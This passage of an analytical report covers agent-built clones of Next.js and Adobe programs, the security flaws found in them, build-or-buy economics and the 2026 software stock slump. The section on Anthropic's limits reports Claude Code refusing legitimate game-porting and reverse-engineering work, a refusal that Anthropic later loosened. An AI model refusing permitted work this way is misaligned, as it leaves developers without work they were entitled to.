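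Lockwood (2026) is more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*. Sumner said the port cost $165,000 over 11 days in May, which Lockwood notes is far more than many open-source maintainers can afford. By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, and open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Lockwood suspects that Anthropic benefits from making the port look finished. The long gap between releases shows that code can be merged months before it is ready to ship, even when the original's creator is in charge, but it doesn't show that the port failed.

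tldraw, which makes a drawing canvas that developers can build into their own products, reacted to the threat in February. It floated moving its tests to a private repository so that nobody could point an agent at them and rebuild the program. Malte Ubl of Vercel called this kind of copy a "slop fork". Steve Ruiz of tldraw later said the proposal had been mostly a joke, and the tests stayed public.

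Hiding the tests would have stopped outside contributors from fully checking their own changes. It would also have given limited protection, since an agent can use the product and compare its own version's behaviour with it. Putting the tests under a copyleft licence would protect even less, because a copier could still run them privately.

### What the tests missed

Cloudflare called vinext experimental, although The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticises the company for putting that warning midway through the announcement. Cloudflare also said in the announcement that customers were already using vinext in production, including a team modernising US government websites that was using it for a test version of CIO.gov.

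Within days, Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, announced that Vercel had found seven security vulnerabilities in vinext. Two were critical, two high, two medium and one low. He called vinext "vibe-coded", a term for software whose makers tell an AI what they want and read little of the resulting code.

The security firm Hacktron then ran its own AI tool on vinext overnight, which returned 45 findings. *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, by Hacktron's founders, Pedhapati and Jaiswal, lists 24 that survived a manual check: four critical, seven high, eight medium, three low and two informational. Several had the same underlying cause, and some matched bugs that Vercel had already reported, so Hacktron's count can't be added to Vercel's. Vercel competes with Cloudflare and Hacktron sells this kind of testing, so both had reasons to publicise what they found, but the flaws were real and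 Cloudflare fixed them.

The worst bug could show one visitor another visitor's private data. vinext had to keep the details of each request separate while handling several at once, but on Workers it mistakenly stored them all in one shared place. Claude's version passed every test because the tests sent only one request at a time.

A second flaw meant vinext could serve one person's profile to everyone. When a request carries login details, Next.js avoids storing the response where other users could receive it, but vinext lacked this rule. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, Next.js's developers added the rule after problems on live sites and never put it in the documentation or the tests. In a third case, parts of vinext that were each correct by themselves interpreted the same web address differently, so a visitor could get past a login check.

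Pedhapati and Jaiswal conclude that rebuilding a program from its tests doesn't reproduce its security, because tests mostly record what a program should do and rarely record everything it must never do. They add that first versions by human programmers are just as fragile. Searching for forbidden behaviour also takes more computing than writing code that passes a known set of tests, and the search grows with the size of the program. The $1,100 therefore bought a program that did what the tests specified, but much of the cost of making it safe came later, and other firms bore part of it.

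### From one week to version 1.0

In late March, Cloudflare added an automated process to vinext that tracks changes in Next.js. The first beta came in July, about 20 weeks after the launch, and by August Cloudflare recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js on Workers. Cloudflare announced version 1.0 on 28 September, more than seven months after the first commit, and called it production-ready (*Next.js applications, powered by Vite*, 2026).

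The team behind Vite, which vinext is built on, joined Cloudflare in June (You, 2026, *VoidZero is joining Cloudflare*). Vite remains open source, and the deal covered several other tools, so its price shouldn't be counted as part of vinext's cost. But Cloudflare now employs the people who maintain the part of vinext that Claude didn't write.

Vercel has meanwhile made Next.js easier to run elsewhere. Its interface for adapting Next.js to other hosts is now stable, and *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* argues that Vercel has an incentive to open the framework further to reduce demand for vinext. Vercel began this work with Cloudflare's help before vinext appeared, so vinext can at most have sped it up.

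Agents also reduce the work of switching that Spolsky warned about. Cloudflare published instructions that a coding agent can follow to move an existing Next.js site to vinext. In simple cases, the owner changes one word in the project's commands.

### Do such copies end open core?

Ubl argued more broadly that slop forks might end open core businesses that depend on licences. A cloud provider that wanted to host a modified AGPL database without sharing its changes could have an agent write a substitute from the public tests, provided courts treat the result as new code.

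vinext is weak evidence for this, for a reason that Ubl himself gave. Next.js has an MIT licence, so Cloudflare could have copied the code and changed it whenever it liked. It chose to rewrite because it wanted to replace Turbopack with Vite. AI made a different design affordable, but no licence had been stopping Cloudflare. What vinext does support is the step about cost, since a rewrite that had defeated several teams became possible for one engineer.

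The copy also depends on the original. Cloudflare's agents check the newest test version of Next.js every day and update vinext to match, so Vercel still decides what Next.js does. Ports of the TypeScript compiler depend on the original in the same way. In *tsrs*, Schwenk (2026) describes another Rust port of the compiler, also written entirely by agents, which cut the time to check his employer's code from 80 seconds to 7. Cloudflare and VoidZero joined that project in October, and *Introducing tsrs* (2026) says it is not a fork, because a port that stops following the TypeScript team's decisions eventually becomes incompatible.

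Bleasel takes this dependence as a sign that the original keeps its value. I think the dependence protects Vercel's influence more than its income. Cloudflare doesn't pay Vercel for the design work it follows, and every customer who moves to Workers stops paying Vercel for hosting. If enough customers moved, Vercel would have less money to spend on Next.js, and vinext would have less new design work to follow.

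Neon, which sells hosted databases, offers another argument against Ubl. One of its employees had an agent copy the Neon console, the website where customers manage their databases. It took about 20 prompts, $100 and half a Saturday afternoon. The agent compared its copy with the real console in a browser and didn't need access to the console's code. The copy left out billing, payments and team management. Neon published the result to argue that "APIs are the product", meaning that the value lies in the service that programs connect to. The copied console still needs a Neon database behind it.

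The experiment shows that Neon's business can withstand having its console copied. The agent never tried to copy the database service, so the experiment doesn't show that the service can't be copied. Selling a service also protects a company better against customers who copy its software than against cloud providers who do. A customer with a free copy of Next.js still needs somewhere to run it, but Cloudflare has its own servers, while Vercel runs on Amazon's. Elastic and Redis faced the same threat from cloud providers, and Neon's example doesn't refute Ubl's argument as it applies to firms in their position.

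How much danger they are in depends on what they make. A database is harder to replace than a small library like chardet, because a copy could pass every published test and still lose data when a server fails or thousands of people write to it at once. vinext's worst flaw appeared when many people used it at once, and customers will tolerate far fewer such mistakes in the system that holds their records.

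## PhotoCraft: free copies of Adobe's programs

Cloudflare's agents could read the code of Next.js and run its tests, but Adobe publishes neither the code nor the tests for Photoshop, its image editor, which it sells by subscription. At the start of October 2026, Brandon Thomas, a software engineer in Atlanta, announced a free, open-source copy called PhotoCraft and copies of six other Adobe programs. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in the programming language Rust. Thomas's project is a more direct test than vinext of whether agents can cheaply replace a program whose code is secret.

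### From seven programs to seventeen

Thomas made the programs because he was frustrated with Adobe's subscription prices and cancellation fees, according to Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* and TechSpot's *Software is over*. On 3 October he announced that he had "vibe coded" replacements for seven of Adobe's programs, in a post reproduced in Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026). Besides PhotoCraft, they are LightCraft for Lightroom (sorting and adjusting photos), VectorCraft for Illustrator (drawing), FilmCraft for Premiere Pro (video editing), EffectCraft for After Effects (animation and visual effects), DesignCraft for InDesign (page layout) and PdfCraft for Acrobat (PDF files). The work took two weeks, according to *ArtCraft* (2026) by PHLEARN, a company that teaches Photoshop.

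Thomas's company, also called ArtCraft, then quickly added more programs. *AI just built fully working clones of Photoshop* (Harris, 2026) shows icons for thirteen programs on 13 October. On the same day, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office* (Harper, 2026) reported that ArtCraft was adding programs like those in Microsoft's office suite. By late November the company had seventeen, including a copy of Figma, a closed-source tool for designing app screens. ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools* labels them "early alpha" or "in development".

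Thomas says he copied nothing that copyright protects. If he is right, Adobe may have little to sue over. Adobe doesn't seem to have responded publicly, though Creative Bloq assumed in October that Adobe's lawyers were already examining the claim.

### The parity figures

Almost every number about the project's progress comes from Thomas or his developers. Thomas first promoted the programs on Reddit, forecasting that within a month they would do roughly 100 percent of what Adobe's programs do. He then told readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the programs were "not anywhere close to ready", according to InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026).

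PhotoCraft's developers originally measured their progress by counting how many of Photoshop's features the copy had. After users began reporting problems, they added a separate score for how ready the program was for professional work, and that score was much lower. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) gives the November figures, and AI Engineer's *Talks & reading editions* (2026) dates Thomas's conference talk to 12 November.

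| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| October | About 100% parity within a month | Thomas, on Reddit |
| October | About 45% ready for professional work | PhotoCraft's developers |
| October | 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours of work left before full parity | PhotoCraft's developers |
| 12 November | More than 60% feature parity | Thomas, in his talk |
| 25 November | About 76% of features present, 46% ready for professional work | PhotoCraft's developers |
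| 25 November | About 1.7 million downloads a day | ArtCraft |

Thomas's 60 percent falls between the developers' two scores, and it isn't clear what he was counting. The readiness score is more useful, and it rose by about one point in six weeks. By then, the month for which Thomas had forecast full parity had passed.

A shortage of agent-hours doesn't explain that. Twenty agents running in parallel day and night would get through 2,300 to 4,100 hours in five to nine days. Thomas may have put the hours into the ten new programs instead, or his developers may have graded PhotoCraft more strictly as complaints came in. The work may also be hard to speed up, because somebody has to find out what is wrong with the program before an agent can fix it.

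The download figure is a poor guide to the number of users. It may include updates, because ArtCraft offers a launcher that installs all the programs and keeps them up to date. Popular AI noted that several programs had new releases on a single day in October. If every user had all seventeen programs and each program changed daily, 100,000 people would account for 1.7 million downloads a day.

### What reviewers found

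Popular AI tested the programs in mid-October and concluded that most professionals could not yet switch. Simple jobs often went surprisingly well. PhotoCraft could edit images with layers, masks and filters, VectorCraft was good enough for ordinary drawing, and PdfCraft handled everyday PDF tasks. Harder jobs exposed bugs, delays and missing behaviour. EffectCraft and DesignCraft had many of the familiar commands, but core professional tasks still failed.

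PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals was exchanging files with Photoshop. Designers save their work in Photoshop's PSD format, which keeps each layer of an image separate so that someone else can keep editing it. Popular AI found PhotoCraft least dependable on PSD files with complex structures specific to Adobe, and advised readers to test it on copies of their own projects before cancelling anything.

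Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) describes a similar experience. Its author, Ernie Smith, was editing an image within a couple of minutes. The programs were fast and took up tens of megabytes instead of hundreds, but their colour pickers and smaller menus were rough. DesignCraft could not find Smith's fonts until he installed an update released a few minutes earlier, and, unlike PhotoCraft, it did not accept a typed colour code.

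LightCraft got the most favorable review, from an experienced Lightroom user who tried it at the end of November. In *Testing LightCraft*, Brennan (2026) found the editing controls very similar to Lightroom's and the export fast. The only surprise in exporting was the folder where the photos were saved. Brennan had a later version than the October reviewers, which probably helped.

ArtCraft's programs also seem to do best where nobody has to exchange Adobe files. Lightroom users start from a camera's files and finish with ordinary images, and Popular AI recommends VectorCraft for jobs where open formats will do.

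### What a finished copy would cost

The developers' estimate of 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours allows a rough calculation of the cost. An agent-hour is presumably one agent working for an hour, and its price depends on the model and on how much text the model reads and writes. Theo Browne's port of the TypeScript compiler gives some idea of that price. It cost $24,047 over two weeks by the lower published figure, or about $72 per hour of elapsed time. If several agents were running throughout, an agent-hour cost less. The table uses assumed prices above and below $72.

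| Assumed price of an agent-hour | Cost of 2,300 hours | Cost of 4,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $23,000 | $41,000 |
| $50 | $115,000 | $205,000 |
| $100 | $230,000 | $410,000 |

These sums leave out what Thomas had already spent, but the first versions took only about two weeks. They also depend on an estimate from a project whose founder had forecast parity within a month. If the true number were ten times the developers' upper figure, 41,000 hours at $100 an hour would cost $4.1 million, which many companies that want a share of Adobe's market could still afford. So the conclusion that agents have made the code cheap would hold even if the estimate were far too low.

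Upkeep soon costs more than the code. If ArtCraft employed two people for PhotoCraft alone, one to direct the agents and one to answer users, it would pay them $400,000 a year, assuming $200,000 each. That is about as much as the highest estimate in the table, and it would recur every year. Like vinext, PhotoCraft also has to keep up with changes to the program it copies.

Directing agents still takes skill. Rick Brewster, who wrote the Windows image editor Paint.NET, admired Claude's tireless work reconstructing the formulas behind the image effects in Direct2D, Microsoft's graphics library (quoted in Willison, 2026). But he had to supervise it closely, because for a time it failed to keep track of which objects in memory were still in use, and it made some bad design decisions.

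File compatibility is the hardest part to assess. On its *PhotoCraft* page for an early release, ArtCraft says that 134 of 135 real Photoshop files "round-trip byte for byte", meaning PhotoCraft can open and save them without changing anything. This protects the owner's data, but a program can pass the test without interpreting the whole file, by storing the parts it can't read and writing them back unchanged. It could still show the picture wrongly, or damage the file once someone edits it. Popular AI's complaints about PSD files concern a later version.

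Cloudflare could check vinext against the tests for Next.js, but Adobe provides no comparable tests for Photoshop. To find out whether PhotoCraft handles a file correctly, its developers need a working copy of Photoshop, a large collection of real files and someone who can tell which differences matter. Some faults don't show up in a file. Popular AI points out that a brush can draw correctly and still feel terrible after long use.

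Neely says customers still have to pay for support, security, compliance, integration and accountability, and accepts that a program rated 46 percent ready is no basis for a purchasing decision. Agents have done more to reduce the cost of retraining, because they can now cheaply copy the small details that held StarOffice back. ArtCraft promises "the menus, shortcuts, panels and tools your hands already know", and reviewers did find the programs familiar.

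Agents also make it cheap to serve customers the original vendor has neglected. Smith complains that Adobe has ignored the experienced users who moved to Linux. ArtCraft releases its programs for Linux as well as Windows and macOS, and most of them also run in a browser. A designer on Linux may find an unfinished copy of Photoshop more useful than the original, which Adobe doesn't offer for Linux.

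### Free editors and paid AI images

ArtCraft doesn't charge for the seventeen programs. Its website also advertises ArtCraft Studio, an app that generates images and video with AI, and links to a pricing page. According to the site, the free programs need no subscription, so Studio presumably brings in the money. Studio appears to continue the company's original product, which the launch text in hunted.space's *ArtCraft* calls "Cursor for film", after the AI code editor Cursor. Customers of the original product could connect AI subscriptions they already had, so ArtCraft may earn little from some customers.

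This fits Spolsky's account of why firms give software away. Someone who edits pictures or films is a likely customer for generated ones, so a free editor is a complement to Studio. The Adobe copies also brought publicity, getting ArtCraft into technology and design magazines within two weeks. If the aim is to attract customers for Studio, PhotoCraft can succeed commercially without matching Photoshop.

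It also means PhotoCraft's future depends on Studio's. Brennan wonders whether ArtCraft will eventually charge for premium features, which would make it an open core business. That would be difficult, because anyone who wanted those features for free could have agents copy them, as Thomas did with Adobe's. If Studio fails, volunteers could take over the code, but they would have to maintain it.

Neely thinks the copies will push prices down even if few customers switch, because companies renewing their subscriptions can now negotiate with a credible alternative. Neely advises vendors who assume that customers can't leave to lower their prices before they have to. The argument is sound in principle, but Neely gives no example of a customer who got a better price this way. The threat to switch is also weak coming from a design agency that exchanges PSD files all day. It is stronger coming from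 people who need basic photo or PDF editing, but many of them already had a free alternative. Canva, which sells subscriptions to an online design service, gives away Affinity, a closed-source program that Creative Bloq says can do most of what people do in Photoshop and Illustrator.

Affinity complicates the case for convergence. An open-source company and a closed-source one both give away an editor and earn their money elsewhere, so they look alike on price and source of income. But Canva made Affinity free without opening its code, and did so before Thomas announced his copies. Competition for customers can make a closed program free without pressure from a copy.

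### Anthropic's limits on copying

Thomas relied on a model from Anthropic, which restricted some kinds of copying around the end of October. Developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was refusing to work on copies of existing games. On 2 November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* quoted Addy Osmani of Anthropic. He explained that the company had added two sentences to the instructions Claude Code gives Opus 5.5, to steer it away from recreating "someone else's specific game", because Anthropic's usage policy forbids infringing intellectual property. Osmani said that original games should still work.

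Some developers thought the rule blocked legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, describes the owner of a small firm, Conflict Simulations, who makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for clients who own the games. Anthropic's support bot told the owner that the rule had no exceptions. The owner appealed and asked Anthropic to target actual infringement and give professionals a way to verify themselves. Another developer replied that these were unauthorised copies like any other unless the clients held the rights. Owning a boxed game doesn't give someone the copyright in it, so the strength of the complaint depends on what rights the clients hold.

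Anthropic loosened the rule within days. On 5 November Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that Claude would now offer to build an original game in the same genre when asked for a copy. Osmani conceded that Claude Code had been resisting projects it should have built.

Complaints that Claude also refused reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works) are harder to assess. Constantin reports that Claude Code's security safeguards flagged one developer's anti-cheat code and another's security review of their own game. These safeguards may be unrelated to the rule on games. Vlk's Czech report, *Stopka pro klony her a Photoshopu, Anthropic v Claudovi zakázal reverzní inženýrství*, describes the limits as also blocking Photoshop clones, which is more than Osmani confirmed.

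A rule against copying games is easier to justify than a rule against copying Photoshop would be. Copyright protects the artwork, music, characters and story that make up much of a game, but it doesn't protect functions, which make up most of an image editor.

The limits don't appear to have stopped ArtCraft, which had more programs in late November than in mid-October. But they add a risk that the table of agent-hours leaves out. Anyone who builds a copy with a company's model will probably need that model, or one like it, to keep the copy up to date, and the company can change what it allows at any time. Anthropic had not announced a new rule when the refusals began, and Claude Code's changelog did not mention one.

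## Software companies' shares, prices and sales in 2026

Investors had worried about AI-built substitutes for months before Thomas released his copies of Adobe's programs. In early 2026 they sold shares in software-as-a-service (SaaS) companies, which rent out software by subscription, so quickly that the press called the fall in prices the "SaaSpocalypse". Dubach, in *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*, credits the name to the investment bank Jefferies.

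### The fall

In January Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. On the 30th, when Cowork was still an experimental preview for Macs, Anthropic added eleven plug-ins, sets of files that equip the agent for fields such as law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The plug-ins were open source, under the Apache licence. The following Tuesday, the S&P 500 software and services index fell nearly 4 percent. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell 16 percent, their largest one-day drop on record.

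By Thursday 5 February the index had fallen for seven sessions in a row and lost about $1 trillion in value, Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters. ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' internal help desks and approvals, fell 7.6 percent that day, Microsoft 5 percent and Salesforce 4.7 percent.

The losing streak began on 28 January, two days before the plug-ins came out, so they can't be the only cause. The Wealth Advisor's *‘Get Me Out’* describes worries that had been building for months and grew when Cowork appeared. Video-game shares had already dropped after Alphabet began releasing Project Genie, which generates explorable worlds from a prompt.

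The plug-ins raised the possibility that an agent would do the work for which people had needed products like Thomson Reuters's databases, although nobody had copied the databases themselves, the way Thomas later copied Photoshop. By the time the index reached its low in April, investors also feared that companies would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) gives this fear as the main reason for the whole fall.

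Published figures for the size of the fall vary because they use different indexes and starting dates.

| What fell or rose | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| IGV, a fund that holds software shares | September 2025 peak to early February | −32% |
| S&P North American Technology Software Index | Start of 2026 to 6 February | More than −20% |
| S&P 500 software and services index | Late January to April low | More than −26% |
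| S&P 500 software and services index | Start of 2026 to 6 October | +5% |
| A software share fund | April to 13 October | +41% |

The first row comes from Dubach, the second from Struta (2026) of S&P Global, the third and fourth from Jose, and the last from Ehsan (2026), *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*. Struta adds that the S&P 500 was flat up to 6 February, so investors were selling software in particular.

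### The recovery

Anthropic helped set off a brief rebound on 24 February, when it announced plug-ins made with partners such as the data company FactSet and Salesforce's messaging service Slack. Partners' shares rose (Reuters, *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*, 2026), but the index fell to a lower point in April. A lasting recovery started in late June. By 6 October the index was at its highest since November 2025, at least 35 percent above its low.

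Shares in security-software firms fell in February after Anthropic released a tool that finds and fixes vulnerabilities. But by October, shares in CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks had more than doubled over the year because companies were spending heavily to defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks.

Share prices can fall a long way while sales keep growing, because they depend on profits many years ahead. A standard formula values a company at its yearly profit divided by *r* − *g*, where *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the permanent growth rate they expect. If *r* is 9 percent and *g* is 4 percent, a company earning $100 million a year is worth $2 billion. If investors lower their estimate of *g* to 2.2 percent, its value falls 26 percent to about $1.47 billion, but its sales next quarter would be almost the same. One quarter's results therefore can't show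 whether investors were right in April.

The recovery also came mostly from changed expectations about later years. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. This raised expected 2026 profits by only 6 percent, far less than the rise in share prices. Falling interest rates don't explain the rest. On 23 September, *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (Moadel, 2026) reported that yields on long-dated US government bonds had reached their highest in nearly two decades. High yields normally make distant profits worth less, yet Atlassian, Monday.com and Salesforce each rose about 3 percent that day while technology shares in general fell.

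The fall in AI-linked shares in October and November had different causes. MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026) lists worries about how companies will finance AI data centres, the resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive, and closer scrutiny from a Democratic Congress. Gil Luria, a D.A. Davidson analyst quoted in the article, expected good results from Adobe and Salesforce to remind investors that some technology companies don't depend on the AI boom.

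Vivek Arya of Bank of America noticed in February that two of investors' fears seemed to conflict. They were marking down companies that build data centres because AI might not earn enough, and software companies because AI would be good enough to replace them. Both fears can be right, though Dubach disagrees. Competition between AI developers could make agents so cheap that they ruin software vendors and still earn too little to pay for the data centres.

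### What event studies measure

Economists can test such fears with an event study, which compares how shares move around an announcement with how they would normally have moved. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) does this for 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It ranks US companies by how sensitive their shares had been to AI over the previous 13 weeks. From the release to five trading days later, shares in the most sensitive group beat those in the least sensitive by 1.7 percentage points on average, or 0.9 points after adjusting for standard influences such as company size. Releases therefore move share prices in favour of companies that investors already associate with AI. But the study covers the whole US market and doesn't separate out subscription software.

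*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines the market's reaction to a few announcements in early 2026, including the reaction around 24 February. Its sample has eight vendors that service old computer systems, sixteen financial companies that rely on such systems, and seven software or infrastructure companies for comparison. Trading in the vendors' shares rose to about twice its usual volume, but their returns were close to zero on average, while the financial companies did worse. Investors evidently disagreed about what the news meant for the vendors. With only eight vendors, one or two large movements could have changed the average. The study also can't show whether software companies lost value, because it uses them as the basis for comparison.

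### Salesforce's sales are still growing

Salesforce, which sells software for keeping track of customers and sales, reported results on 2 December. Revenue for August to October was $11.63 billion, up 13 percent on a year earlier and more than analysts expected (Wheatley, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, 2026). About $470 million of that came from Informatica, a data-management company (Xinhua, *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income*, 2026). Salesforce completed its purchase of Informatica in November 2025, so the year-earlier figure included nothing from it. Without Informatica, revenue grew by 8 to 9 percent.

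The shares still fell more than 10 percent after the announcement, because Salesforce forecast growth of only 8 to 10 percent for the next quarter. Part of that slowdown is due to the comparison, since Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier. Analysts knew this and had still expected more, but the midpoint of the forecast was only 1 percent below their figure. A drop that large after a 1 percent shortfall shows that investors are still nervous about the company's future.

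Contracts are a better guide than revenue to whether customers are staying. Salesforce's customers had committed to pay it $33.6 billion over the following 12 months, 14 percent more than a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026). Acquisitions also raised this total, and Salesforce expects its growth to slow to 9 percent, below the 11 percent analysts had forecast.

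Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable" and said the company had lengthened its contracts in every segment. Longer contracts make revenue safer, but they also delay evidence of customers leaving, because a customer who decided this summer to build a replacement may keep paying until the contract ends.

Benioff doesn't blame any lost sales on customers building their own software. *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’* (Millward, 2026) reports that he said in August that AI models depend on customer-management software, and that agents' use of Salesforce through two common connection methods had risen sixfold. This supports the claim that agents need the data Salesforce holds. It's still unclear how Salesforce will charge for it, because a company whose agents do more of the work may need fewer employees with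 paid seats.

These results show little sign of price cuts. Salesforce's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 21.3 to 22.8 percent, which would be hard to achieve while offering deep discounts. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, expects vendors to spend their own savings from AI on new features instead of lowering prices.

According to Jose, strong earnings at companies including Salesforce, ServiceNow and Accenture drove the recovery. Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data, has beaten revenue forecasts since it went public in 2020, according to MarketWatch. On 9 December, Adobe will report its first results since the free copies of its programs appeared.

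### Build or buy, as an inequality

Malo and colleagues compare the total cost of buying a piece of software with the total cost of building it, over a fixed number of months. In a simplified yearly form, a company should keep its subscription while

*n* × *p* < *B*/*T* + *R* + *S* + *U* + *F*

Here *n* is the number of users and *p* is the yearly price per user. *B* is the one-off cost of building a substitute, checking it and moving to it, and *T* is the number of years the company expects to use it. The yearly costs are *R* for running it, *S* for securing it, *U* for supporting and maintaining it, and *F* for expected losses from failures (the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost).

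The numbers below are invented for illustration. Both companies rent the same product, the small one at $600 per user and the large one at a discounted $400. Each would build its own substitute with coding agents and use it for five years.

| Yearly cost | Ten people | Ten thousand people |
|---|---|---|
| **Subscription (*n* × *p*)** | **$6,000** | **$4,000,000** |
| Building, spread over five years (*B*/*T*) | $1,000 | $600,000 |
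| Running (*R*) | $600 | $300,000 |
| Securing (*S*) | $1,000 | $900,000 |
| Supporting (*U*) | $6,240 | $1,600,000 |
| Expected failures (*F*) | $500 | $1,000,000 |
| **Substitute, total** | **$9,340** | **$4,400,000** |

Both companies should keep the subscription. For the small company, the decision depends on how long maintenance takes. The table assumes that an employee who costs $60 an hour spends two hours a week keeping the tool working. If maintenance took less than about 55 minutes a week, building would be cheaper. At two hours a week, the substitute would cost $8,340 a year even if an agent wrote the program for nothing, which is more than the subscription costs.

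The large company is closer to switching because it spreads the cost of support over a thousand times as many users. If the code were free, its substitute would cost $3.8 million, just below the subscription. Its decision depends mostly on the risk of failure. The table uses a 5 percent annual chance of a $20 million failure. At 3 percent the two options would cost the same, and the company cannot reliably tell 3 percent from 5 percent until it has run the program for some time.

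The inequality also limits what a vendor can charge. If better agents reduced the large company's other costs by $1 million a year, the substitute would cost $3.4 million, and the vendor would have to cut its price by $600,000 to be sure of keeping the customer. Neely expects this kind of price cut at renewal, without customers leaving.

Klotz cites a common rule of thumb that operating, maintaining and improving software takes 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost. By that rule, agents that wrote the first version for free would save only 20 to 40 percent of the lifetime cost. The rule comes from studies published between 1980 and 2002, which covered software written by people. Agents now do some maintenance too, so they could save more than that. But Klotz thinks supervision, security and quality checks still take a lot of human work, and companies also have to pay for the AI.

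AI coding agents barely reduce the cost of complying with regulation. EU rules for banks, critical infrastructure and medical devices require documentation and certification, which established vendors have spent years putting in place. Vendors of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so a company that builds its own payroll system has nobody else to hold liable if the system breaks the law. Klotz, reasoning from economic theory rather than from data on what companies have done, concludes that building software in-house makes most sense for simple utilities and for tools specific to one company's way of working.

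### Who has replaced a subscription?

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said it had stopped using Salesforce, and many people took this as proof that AI could replace such products. In March 2025 he explained that Klarna had combined its scattered data in its own system rather than replacing Salesforce with an AI model, and that it still bought software from other vendors. He doubted that most companies would do the same.

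Survey results suggest that smaller decisions of this kind are common. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses from 97 countries, found that 32 percent of respondents reported a software purchase their organisation had decided against. According to Forkast, the share was nearly half among the 6 percent of respondents who credit AI with at least 5 percent of their company's operating profit, and 31 percent among the others. Some of these decisions may have been small, because the question covered any software "product or feature", according to McKinsey's *Four perspectives on what matters now in AI*. The question also covered only purchases that organisations never made, so it doesn't measure how many cancelled a subscription or later went back to one.

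The accounting firm EY (2026) surveyed at least 500 US executives in July, and many said their organisations were developing custom software in-house. Most also said they were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the cost of tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. A company that builds a tool around an AI model pays for tokens every time someone uses the tool, which raises *R* in the inequality. It also comes to depend on an AI provider instead of a software vendor, although Klotz thinks this dependence is easier to escape because the company owns its code.

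Software purchases hold up better in the wider statistics. Yearly Homebrew installs of Notion, a commercial program for notes and shared documents, rose from 6,140 in 2019 to 60,782 in 2026, and AppFlowy, an open-source alternative, reached 2.4 percent of Notion's total. Software that US companies write for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent of software investment between 2022 and 2025. Malo and colleagues point out that this decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statistics value in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If the same developers use agents to write twice as much, the figure doesn't change.

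### Too early or mistaken?

*The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) argues that investors were right about the threat but wrong about when it would arrive and which companies it would hurt first. One person can decide to replace a personal productivity tool and can switch easily, so Selland expects AI companies to win there first. Systems that hold a company's central records, such as Salesforce and Workday, would then lose one task at a time. The new open-source alternatives that Malo and colleagues found fit the first half of this prediction. All six candidates to replace Screen Studio, a screen recorder, appeared after February 2025, as did four of the five for Smallpdf, which edits PDF files. It is unknown how many paying customers they have won.

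Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, shows how fast users can leave once they have an alternative. Monthly questions have fallen by 99 percent since 2022, to 986 in September 2026, although the decline started years before ChatGPT. A company leaving Salesforce has to end a contract, move its data and retrain its staff, which Stack Overflow's users did not, so even a justified fear about Salesforce's future would take much longer to show up in its sales.

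Analysts who think the fear was mistaken point out that customers were paying for much more than code. Salesforce released a plug-in on 2 December that lets people use its records inside ChatGPT, after similar ones for Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Desiree Motamedi, who runs its product marketing, said the permissions and controls customers have set up still apply there. If customers value those controls, Salesforce can keep their business even if they stop using its own interface.

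Salesforce's spending supports this view. It has the same coding agents as everyone else, yet this year it has bought or agreed to buy Fin and Cresta, which automate customer service, and Braze, which makes marketing tools, for about $12 billion in total. If most of those companies' value were in their code, Salesforce could have written its own for far less. It may also have been buying growth, as it did with Informatica, but that growth comes from the customers it gains with each company.

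The evidence so far supports this view for systems that hold central records and Selland's view for small tools that one person chooses, but that could change in either case. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management, quoted by Jose, expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when more data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies. By then, many customers who signed contracts before the agents improved will have had to decide whether to renew.

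## Cal.com closes its code and Discourse keeps its code open

Cal.com sells scheduling software that lets customers connect a calendar and publish their free times for other people to book. Bleasel used to cite it as the model open alternative to a closed tool, Calendly. Cal.com published its code under the AGPL and earned money from hosting and from features that larger customers need. Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* describes how this brought in business cheaply. Developers found the code on GitHub, ran it themselves, and introduced it at work when their employers needed company-wide logins or support.

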